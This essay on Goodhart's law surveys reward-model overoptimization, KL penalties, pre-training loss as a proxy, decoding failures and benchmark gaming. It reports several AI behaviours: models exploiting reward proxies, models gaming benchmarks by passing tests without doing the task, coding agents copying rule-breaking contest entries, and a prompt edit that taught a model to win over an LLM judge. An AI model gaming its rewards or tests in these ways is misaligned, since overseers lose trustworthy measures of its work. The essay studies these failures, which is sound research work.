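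Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data, so no theory supports the exact shapes. They tested only the best-of-n formula as an advance prediction, settling on it using n up to 1,000 and then confirming it with n up to 60,000.

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved the model less than best-of-n and did less damage past the peak. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, whereas reinforcement learning changes it in many steps, some of which may affect neither score. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

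### What changes the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, though less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, regardless of size. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not change it.

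The size of the optimized model mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, so it had less to gain. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This suggests that bigger models don't exploit a proxy any faster, but the evidence is weak because Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes.

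### Which Goodhart effects the formulas contain

Gao and colleagues attribute the α term to regressional Goodhart. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. If it rises by 1.5 per unit of d while the gold score initially rises by 1.0, a third of the apparent gain is noise, similar to the share 1 − ρ² when errors are normal.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β, the coefficient that lowers the true reward as optimization continues, mostly to extremal Goodhart. As optimization continues, the answers become less like those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Larger proxies have a smaller β, which on this reading means they cope better with unfamiliar answers.

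Causal Goodhart would be hard to tell from regressional Goodhart in these curves. In a causal case, a proxy may learn to reward length because informative answers tend to be both better and longer, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues think their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a model manipulates the proxy on purpose. They warn that the formulas may break down for models that can do this.

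Attributing β to extremal failure is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Normally distributed noise that is equally large for all answers can't make the gold score fall, so the fall must have another cause. Extremal failure is one possibility. Another is noise that is larger for bad answers, which lowers quality under strong selection even if all the answers resemble the proxy's training data.

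### The same rise and fall with human raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already seen this pattern with real people in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They paid raters to compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained reward models on the comparisons, and used reinforcement learning to optimize language models against those reward models. With moderate optimization, raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

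Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against one of their earlier reward models, with progressively weaker limits on optimization. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more of it, raters liked them less and less while the reward model predicted they would like them more. One summarizer moved 250 nats from its starting point, and best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples per post to go that far.

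"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also reports best-of-n experiments with n up to 2,048, using ROUGE and three reward models as separate proxies. Summary quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level under ROUGE than under the reward models. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from a model trained only by imitation, but only about half the time, no better than chance, on pairs from a model trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with raters 62 percent of the time on the latter pairs.

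The reward models had flaws that ordinary comparisons would not reveal. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the largest reward model tested this way scored the improved version higher only about two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three quarters of the time. The same model scored a post's title written twice higher than the title written once about 40% of the time.

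Stiennon and colleagues also compared summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning that had the same average reward. Raters judged them similar in quality, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' later result and is evidence against the idea that gradient training is harmful in itself.

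### When a KL penalty fails

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

reward − λ × KL

where λ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked only as a way of stopping early. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. They caution that this result could depend on the training settings.

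In theory, the penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the original model, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, one answer in a billion gets a reward above 1,000. If training makes such answers as common as one in a hundred, the average reward rises by about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead makes rewards above a million as common as one in 100,000, the average rises by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 points would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

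If those extreme rewards come from the proxy's errors, the rare answers that earn them are no better than the rest. The other answers are unchanged, so the average quality is about what it was before training.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores from the open reward model Starling and found no text that would raise the average reward much at a low KL divergence. If a model gave the best text from that search 1 percent of the time, the KL divergence would be 13.4 nats, and the average reward would rise by only 0.026. Choosing high-scoring ordinary answers would raise the average reward far more for the same KL divergence.

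Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty makes quality rise without limit, yet Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent, because text that triggers a large error may also have features that people dislike. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not. In either case, they argue, a KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

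### Why reinforcement learning turns against the goal

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation that involves no noise. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids where an agent moves between squares. Each way of behaving in such a world can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in this space. The further a point lies in that direction, the more reward the behaviour earns.

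If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and must continue along it. The direction along the face that raises the proxy fastest may lower the true reward.

For example, let the true reward be x + y and the proxy be y alone, so that the angle between their gradients is 45 degrees. A step of length 1 straight up raises both rewards by 1, so the scores at this stage give no sign that the two will diverge. Then the path meets a wall and can keep raising y only by sliding along it, where each step of length 1 changes x by −0.8 and y by +0.6. Each of these steps raises the proxy by 0.6 and lowers the true reward by 0.2.

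Karwowski and colleagues generated 30,400 combinations of worlds, rewards and settings, with proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. The true reward fell at some point during optimization in 19.3 percent of them. In the rest it never fell, even though the agent went on to essentially maximize the proxy. The true reward fell less often when the proxy was at a smaller angle to it. The 19.3 percent figure depends on how they drew their random worlds and proxies, so it doesn't carry over to real metrics.

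They also derive a rule for stopping in time. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, θ is 45 degrees and the vector's length is 1, so the threshold is 0.71. The first stretch gains 1 per unit, so training continues, but sliding along the wall gains only 0.6, so training stops at the wall.

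The rule prevented every decline in the simulations, but it was so cautious that it gave up 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the world. It also requires knowing the angle θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than the assumed one.

### Measurements from 2026

Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly as

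√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. The formula explained between 97 and 99 percent of the variation, for both best-of-n and a method that shifts the whole distribution of answers towards higher rewards.

A simple model in which answer quality is normally distributed explains why two limits appear. First, moving K nats from the original model can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good the information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. Even perfect use of the data therefore amounts to picking the best answer in it that suits the question, and the expected gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of suitable answers.

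The allowed KL should therefore grow in proportion to ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the useful KL takes roughly the square of the original number of comparisons and raises the gain by only about 40 percent. The formula levels off beyond the data limit, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn downwards, so it is better at describing what the data can support than the damage from going too far.

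*Rubric Dropout* (2026) examines a newer kind of proxy, the rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading each answer. In its unmodified baseline run, a model was trained on medical questions and then given a harder medical test from another source. The model's gold score on that test peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and had fallen below that by step 600, while its rubric score kept rising to 72 percent. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Rubrics spell out what a good answer contains, which a single learned score does not, but they did not prevent this pattern.

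### Twenty bits from a million submissions

Two decades of competition on BLEU and ImageNet accuracy produced no downturn like these. One possible explanation is that selecting among finished systems is a weak form of optimization. Choosing the best of a million submissions supplies about 20 bits of optimization (log₂ of a million), or 18.5 bits by the best-of-n formula. People designed every submission to be a sensible translator or classifier, and the contests took years, which gave researchers time to notice failures. Gradient training adjusts millions or billions of parameters at once and passes through many models that nobody designed or inspected.

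The number of bits alone doesn't support this explanation. The 18.5 bits from a million submissions equal 12.8 nats, more than the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI could typically reach by reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization before the true objective began to fall.

But these figures are not directly comparable, because a language model's KL divergence is usually measured per answer, while a leaderboard's 20 bits cover a whole system. Best-of-1,000 supplies 8.5 bits for every question, or 8,500 bits over 1,000 questions. Spread over ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the leaderboard's 20 bits come to 0.0004 bits per image, far too little to fit the quirks of individual photographs. This is consistent with how little reusing the test set inflated scores.

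Twenty bits of selection are enough, however, to favour a bias that affects every input in the same way. If half the systems in a translation contest happen to use the reference translators' favourite wording, picking one of them takes a single bit. Because a leaderboard applies only a few bits of selection, it gives some protection against exploits that need separate tuning for each input, but hardly any against a shared bias such as BLEU's bias against paraphrase.

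*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also argues that a method that can move a model further does not necessarily do more harm. A large change may go in directions where the proxy is accurate, while a tiny one can exploit the proxy's flaws. In one production system, an automatic edit to a model's prompt raised the share of its explanations that an LLM judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The edit had only taught the model vocabulary that the judge tended to accept, and the model's precision at identifying defects did not change.

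An exploit's frequency in the starting distribution matters more than the number of bits, because a search usually misses an exploit that is rare enough. Human design makes exploits rarer. Nobody submits a translation system that shuffles its output into gibberish, even though BLEU would often score the shuffled text the same as the original. A language model that samples its answers has no such filter beyond what it learned from human text.

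Gradient training can also be harmless without such a filter. The ImageNet networks learned by gradient descent to match the labels of the training photographs. A classifier can only output one of 1,000 categories, so it cannot produce a bizarre output that scores higher than it should.

### Selection over many rounds

The twenty-bit figure is for a single round of selection, but research communities select over many rounds. Suppose a model learns to reproduce exactly the distribution of its own best-of-4 answers, then repeats the process from the improved model. After ten rounds, its distribution is the same as best-of-1,048,576 (4¹⁰) from the original model, although no round compared more than four answers. Much of the power of reinforcement learning comes from this accumulation, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. An exploit that initially appeared in one in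 ten million answers can become common as training reinforces milder versions of it.

The optimization pressure that benchmark communities apply also accumulates. If a field picked the best of 100 variants every year for 20 years, and each year's variants inherited everything that made the previous winner score well, the result would be equivalent to choosing the best of 10⁴⁰ candidates, or about 130 bits of selection. Inheritance in research is much looser, but AlexNet's successors did keep most of what made it win. So the claim that communities apply little optimization pressure holds at most for a single round.

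A better explanation is that something checks the goal between rounds. Gao and colleagues estimate how much this could help in reinforcement learning, where developers can collect fresh human comparisons and retrain the reward model as training proceeds. If the total distance d is split into k equal parts with a new reward model for each, their formula gives

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so the gain is β × d × ln k. Updating four times instead of twice adds as much as updating twice instead of once. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail for very large k. It also leaves the α term alone, so fresh data would cure the downturn but not the share of each gain that is noise.

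WMT's annual human ratings gave translation research a looser version of metric retraining, and other groups' use of the winning designs may have done the same for image classification. Nobody knows how much either contributed to progress.

### Overfitting and early stopping

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in 2022 that Goodhart's law and overfitting are the same phenomenon. A model's training examples are a proxy for the new examples its developers want it to handle well. At first, performance on both improves. Once the model has learned what the two sets have in common, its training score keeps improving while its performance on new examples stalls and then gets worse. He calls this decline the strong version of Goodhart's law and considers it extremely general.

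The analogy matches the curves reported by Gao and colleagues and by Stiennon and colleagues, but the claim that it holds generally is too strong. In about four out of five cases simulated by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward never declined. When the proxy equals the goal plus a constant, optimizing it never harms the goal.

Sohl-Dickstein suggests borrowing remedies for overfitting. These include penalizing departures from typical behaviour, as the KL term does, and injecting random noise. He considers early stopping the most effective. Developers track performance on a separate validation set and stop training when it begins to fall, even if the training score is still improving. In the rubric experiment, stopping at the peak would have left the medical model's gold score about 3 points higher than its average over the last 200 steps, and the science model's about 17 points higher.

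He also notes that models overfit worst when their capacity roughly matches the difficulty of the task. In his example, a model with 10 parameters passes through 10 data points but swings wildly between them, while models with 4 and 10,000 parameters give smooth curves. This may not apply to the model that does the optimizing, since Gao and colleagues tested two sizes of that model and both peaked at almost the same KL.

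The analogy between overfitting and overoptimizing a proxy is weakest when it is used to justify early stopping as a remedy. A validation set for overfitting is easy to obtain because it consists of more examples of the kind the developers already have. Early stopping against a proxy requires a separate measurement of the goal, and nobody would need the proxy if the goal were easy to measure. Gao and colleagues had such a measurement only because they had defined the gold model as the truth, and Stiennon and colleagues had to pay raters for theirs. ImageNet researchers had no comparable measurement until the 2019 replication, so deliberate early stopping can't explain why their progress carried over to new photographs.

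## Next-word prediction as a training objective

Large language models undergo far more gradient training than any system described so far, on an objective that is only a proxy for what people want. In pre-training, the longest stage of their development, engineers adjust a model's weights so that it better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, often trillions of tokens of it. People want the model to answer questions or write working programs. Models with lower prediction error have generally been more useful, which should not happen if gradient descent on a proxy always gives bad results.

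### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p averaged over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in bits, −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| committee | 1/16 | 4 |
| postponed | 1/32 | 5 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 |
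| vote | 1/4 | 2 |

The total loss is 12 bits, so the cross-entropy is 3 bits per token, or 2.08 nats. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits, which is 2³ = 8. The model's average loss is therefore the same as if it had assigned equal probability to eight tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1. Researchers also divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. With spaces, these four words are 29 bytes long, which gives 0.41 bits per byte.

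### Perplexity and human ratings

Google's Meena chatbot provided early evidence that a model's next-word prediction score tracks the quality of its replies. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained versions of Meena that differed in size, design and length of training. Raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the team averaged the two percentages. They needed both measures because sensibleness alone is easy to achieve. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" was rated sensible 70 percent of the time but never specific, while DialoGPT, a real chatbot, was rated sensible 62 percent of the time.

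Perplexity explained 93 percent of the variation in the combined rating when people chatted freely with the models, and 94 percent on a fixed set of prompts. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72 percent, while people scored 86 percent. The close relationship surprised the team, because earlier studies of dialogue had found that BLEU and similar metrics agreed poorly with human ratings. The team also cautioned that the trend might not continue at lower perplexities. All the versions were trained on the same 40 billion words, which later work suggests matters a great deal.

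### Pre-training loss and later ability

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They plotted each model's loss on ordinary text, x, against its loss on test questions, y, and found that curves of the form

y = K(x − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

fitted well. Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ set the curve's shape. Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, even when one was a Transformer and the other was Mamba, a very different design. Size and optimizer settings also made little difference, but changing the training data moved the whole curve.

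The test measure in that study was also a prediction loss, computed on the correct answer to each question. Mamba never did better than chance on one set of science questions, although its loss on them followed the curve. A tight relationship between losses therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss, across model sizes and several strategies for expanding the training data. Some changes to the data evidently don't disrupt the relationship between loss and accuracy.

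Averages can hide irregular results on single tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, results were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse. Some of this irregularity again comes from range restriction. One group of models showed no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared among models with a wider range of losses.

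The choice of validation text can also change which models look better. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on text from C4, a web collection, models trained on another web collection, RedPajama, looked better on a test of conversational question answering than models trained on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

When the training data is fixed, pre-training loss tracks task accuracy much more closely. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used this loss to decide whether a Transformer should normalize its internal signals before each processing step (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They trained hundreds of small models of each kind, and pre-norm achieved lower loss for the same amount of computation across the sizes they tested. They then checked loss against accuracy on several simple tasks, such as easy science questions,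 and found that models with equal loss had similar accuracy, whichever design they used.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports exceptions on the same design question. Its post-norm model, Keel, did better on downstream tasks than a pre-norm model with slightly lower loss. Among pre-norm models, a narrow 256-layer network slightly outperformed a wide 64-layer one that had a much lower loss. These comparisons used training loss, which a model can lower by memorizing, and the networks were far larger than those Lourie and colleagues trained. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

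Pre-training loss is also an imperfect guide to a model's final quality because developers fine-tune the model afterwards. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) studied weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Models with lower pre-training loss tended to do better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, but the amount of weight decay that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best final model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a small model, OLMo-1B, did over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning when it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any later change.

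These failures of the proxy are mild. After trillions of tokens of optimization, the known effects are drops of a few percent on some benchmarks or a wrong choice between two similar settings. By comparison, the summarizer trained on ROUGE-L alone lost more than a third of its readability rating.

### Why the loss is hard to game

Part of the explanation is mathematical. If P is the distribution of real text and Q is the model's distribution, the expected loss is

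H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where H(P), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself. No model can reduce H(P), and the KL divergence is zero only when Q equals P. Suppose that after "the committee postponed the", people write "vote" 70 percent of the time and "meeting" 30 percent. A model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 nats. One that exaggerates, with 90 and 10 percent, has a loss of 0.76. A model that is certain of "vote" has an infinite loss the first time "meeting" appears.

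Cross-entropy compares a language model's predictions with one observed text at a time. Across many texts, each wording appears about as often as people use it, so the model scores best when the probability it gives each wording matches that frequency. BLEU, which scores a translation by its word overlap with reference translations, is biased against valid paraphrases, and averaging over more sentences does not remove that bias.

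Matching the distribution of human text is only a proxy for usefulness, since an ideal predictor would also reproduce people's mistakes. But the task requires many of the abilities people want from a model. For example, predicting the total at the bottom of an invoice requires addition.

Developers can also measure the loss on fresh text with little effort. Meena had 2.6 billion weights, enough to overfit its 61 billion tokens of training data over 164 passes. The team saw the loss on held-out text rise while the training loss fell, and added dropout to counter the overfitting. With this objective, early stopping requires only held-out text, not new human ratings.

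Perhaps most important, a model in pre-training is scored on text that people wrote, not on its own output. In reinforcement learning, a model that happens to produce a strange output with a high reward will learn to produce it more often. In pre-training, making such an output more likely doesn't improve the score, because the output doesn't appear in the text people wrote.

The next-word prediction loss barely constrains the probabilities of strings that people never write, as long as those probabilities are small. Suppose a translation model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.4, so the whole translation has a probability of about one in 90 million. If the model also gives a probability of one in a million to ending the translation before the first word, its loss rises by only about a millionth of a nat per sentence. A program that samples translations from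 the model would almost never output the empty one, but a program that searches for the most probable translation would choose it, because it is about 90 times as probable as the good one.

### The most probable translation

Translation systems search for probable outputs, but beam search, the usual method, keeps so few partial translations that it often misses the most probable one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search program that always finds it. Each added word can only lower a translation's probability, so the program discards any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete translation found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German Transformer.

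| Search method | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | BLEU | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 73.6% | 29.3 | 1.02 |
| Beam search, 10 beginnings | 57.7% | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Exact search | 0% | 2.1 | 0.06 |

The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 percent of the sentences. It was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens, as expected, since the probability of a full translation shrinks with every word. A stronger Transformer still ranked the empty translation highest for 25.8 percent of sentences.

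Strengthening the search therefore has a similar effect to optimizing harder in the reward-model experiments. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that BLEU rises until beam search keeps 10 partial translations, then falls as the outputs become too short. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that ordinary neural translation needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory.

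Most of the damage came from length. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many outputs were still much too short. When they fixed the length to match the reference, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for beam search. Dividing each translation's score by its length, a common correction, brought exact search to 36.4, which they did not consider a full fix because beam search scored 37.0 without the correction. But a gap of 0.6 BLEU points is too small to be much evidence about quality, and these tests covered only the 48 percent of sentences on which the slower constrained searches finished.

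### Repetition in open-ended text

In open-ended writing, the most probable text is also poor because it can be very unlike typical text, and this would be true even with a perfect model. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But 100 real tosses would almost never all land heads, so a sequence of 100 heads would be easy to recognize as fake.

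Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of gap in language in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages using different methods for choosing words, then measured GPT-2's perplexity on the results. They also counted how many continuations ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
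|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable word at each step | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 beginnings | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The model gave the repetitive text a much higher probability than human text. Loops continue because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. When beam search kept 64 or more candidate beginnings, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately, much as the translation systems did. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, training larger models on the same objective would not solve the problem.

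Random sampling failed in the opposite way. GPT-2 gave small probabilities to tens of thousands of unsuitable words, and together these were chosen often enough to derail the text. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which considers only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95 percent. Its output closely matched the perplexity of human text and scored best on a test that combined human judgement with diversity. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?*, a 2020 paper, proposes an explanation from psycholinguistics for why a small beam produces good text.

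Asked "Why do you like the ocean?", the version of the Meena chatbot with a perplexity of 10.2 produced ten replies through beam search, such as "I don't like the ocean, I love it." All ten had much higher model scores than the varied replies that the same model produced by sampling. The team therefore drew 20 random replies and kept the most probable. This best-of-20 selection applies only about 2 nats of optimization, so although the model score was useless under a thorough search, it still helped with light selection.

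### Whether researchers game perplexity

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, uses pre-training as his example of a field with a trusted metric. In a footnote to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), he writes that pre-training "isn't a jungle of people figuring out how to Goodhart perplexity". He thinks someone who wanted to could probably game such metrics, but that this hardly matters in practice.

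Some public evidence suggests that training improvements found on a small model can carry over to much larger ones. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, describes the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set validation loss in the shortest time. Muon, a method for updating weights that came out of the contest, was later used to train very large models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, which would be unlikely if it only lowered the loss of one small model.

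There are easy ways to lower perplexity. One is to change how text is split into tokens. In the earlier example, suppose that "postponed" becomes two tokens with probabilities of 1/16 and 1/2. The total loss is still 12 bits, but it is spread over five tokens, so perplexity falls from 8 to 5.3 without any improvement in prediction. Bits per byte stays at 0.41, which is why Mayilvahanan and colleagues used it to compare models with different tokenizers. Another way is to train on text that resembles the validation text, and changing the units does not correct for that.

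In 2026, OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest to predict unseen text in as few bits per byte as possible. The model and code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training had to take under ten minutes on eight processors. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) report in *Parameter Golf* that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte.

In notes titled *Parameter Golf*, a contestant named Maine recorded that training for ten passes on the validation data lowered the loss by 0.059, more than a third of that whole gain. The organisers banned the method. A milder version, in which the model trains on each token only after predicting it, lowered the loss by 0.037. Another contestant, Maio, in *Return to the Competition*, used a cache of short word sequences to reach a score of 0.9642, well below the best verified score. The organisers then banned such caches retroactively.

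OpenAI wrote afterwards, in *What Parameter Golf taught us*, that it had been impressed by the entrants' creativity and "rule-bending", but that AI coding agents had made entries harder to review and score. It found that when an entry outside the rules got an unusually good score, other contestants' agents sometimes copied the invalid idea and kept working on it. This is adversarial Goodhart, and the organisers had to rule on which gains counted. Marks says pre-training research does without such rulings.

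The difference is probably what people do with the model afterwards. Contestants needed only the score, whereas a company that pre-trains a model has to use it, and an artificially low loss would waste an expensive training run. Marks's remark also concerns people who design architectures, usually with the training data held fixed. Lourie and colleagues warn that changing the data breaks the link between pre-training loss and ability, so researchers who change it can't rely on loss in the same way. They still need benchmarks to test what their models can do.

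## Benchmarks that developers and models can game

A company gains nothing by faking a low pre-training loss, but it can gain a great deal from a high score on a public benchmark because customers and investors see it. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores on one leaderboard. With so much at stake, adversarial Goodhart becomes likely. Developers can choose which model to submit and what to train it on. The newest models can also game a benchmark themselves, by passing a test without doing the task.

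Developers can spoil a comparison between models by making small changes to how they run a benchmark. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's model o1 on a coding benchmark and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. According to Reiter, OpenAI had changed how it ran the test. The change was perhaps defensible, but it made the score useless for comparing o1 with other companies' models.

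### Publishing the best of several versions

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a university project, ranks language models by having visitors compare their answers. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores, giving a model more credit for beating a strong opponent. Visitors write new requests every day, so developers have no fixed set of answers to memorise.

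In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, compared with 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on the site, and they started the study because one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer contests than its rivals.

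Publishing only the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so between two equal models one extra point changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points. The share of wins in n votes has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, so the score has a standard error of about

σ = 347 / √n points

On average, the highest of N such scores exceeds the true score by σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, as in the earlier example of a hundred candidates.

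| Identical versions tested | Average overstatement with 1,000 votes each (points) | With 3,000 votes each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model twice without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

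In practice, versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the highest-scoring one is real. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting adds an error with a standard deviation of 11. The top version will score about 46 points above the average, with about 35 of those points coming from better quality and 11 from voting error.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the study. It estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and that the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. That is correct for the part of the gain due to luck. If a model keeps its 1,000 private votes and collects 2,000 new ones, a third of that part remains. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions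 in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for.

LMArena has a good objection to the larger gains that Singh and colleagues simulated. The gains depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues had to assume. They give about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for ten in another.

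LMArena adds that any boost beyond luck must come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is right if the goal is to win visitors' votes, but the votes may only be a proxy for usefulness. In that case, a developer who tests 27 versions and picks the highest scorer also selects for whatever pleases visitors without helping them. Fresh votes won't correct that, because the new visitors have the same tastes.

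Developers also get data from private versions, since they see the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with a language model as judge, and LMArena replied that gains on it are no evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues point to a correlation of 98.6 percent between ArenaHard and human votes. But a correlation among existing models doesn't guarantee that training a model to do better on one measure will improve it on the other, as the tuning experiments with METEOR showed. The experiment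 is good evidence that Arena data teaches a model to handle Arena-like requests, but weaker evidence that it helps the model win more votes.

### Test questions in the training data

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* sets out conditions that must hold for a test score to estimate accuracy on new examples, one of which is that the test is independent of the model. ImageNet researchers tuned their designs to the test images but did not normally train on them. Language model developers train on text from across the public web, which includes the tests. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large public training collection for benchmark entries and found 27.7 percent of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and 32.6 percent of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

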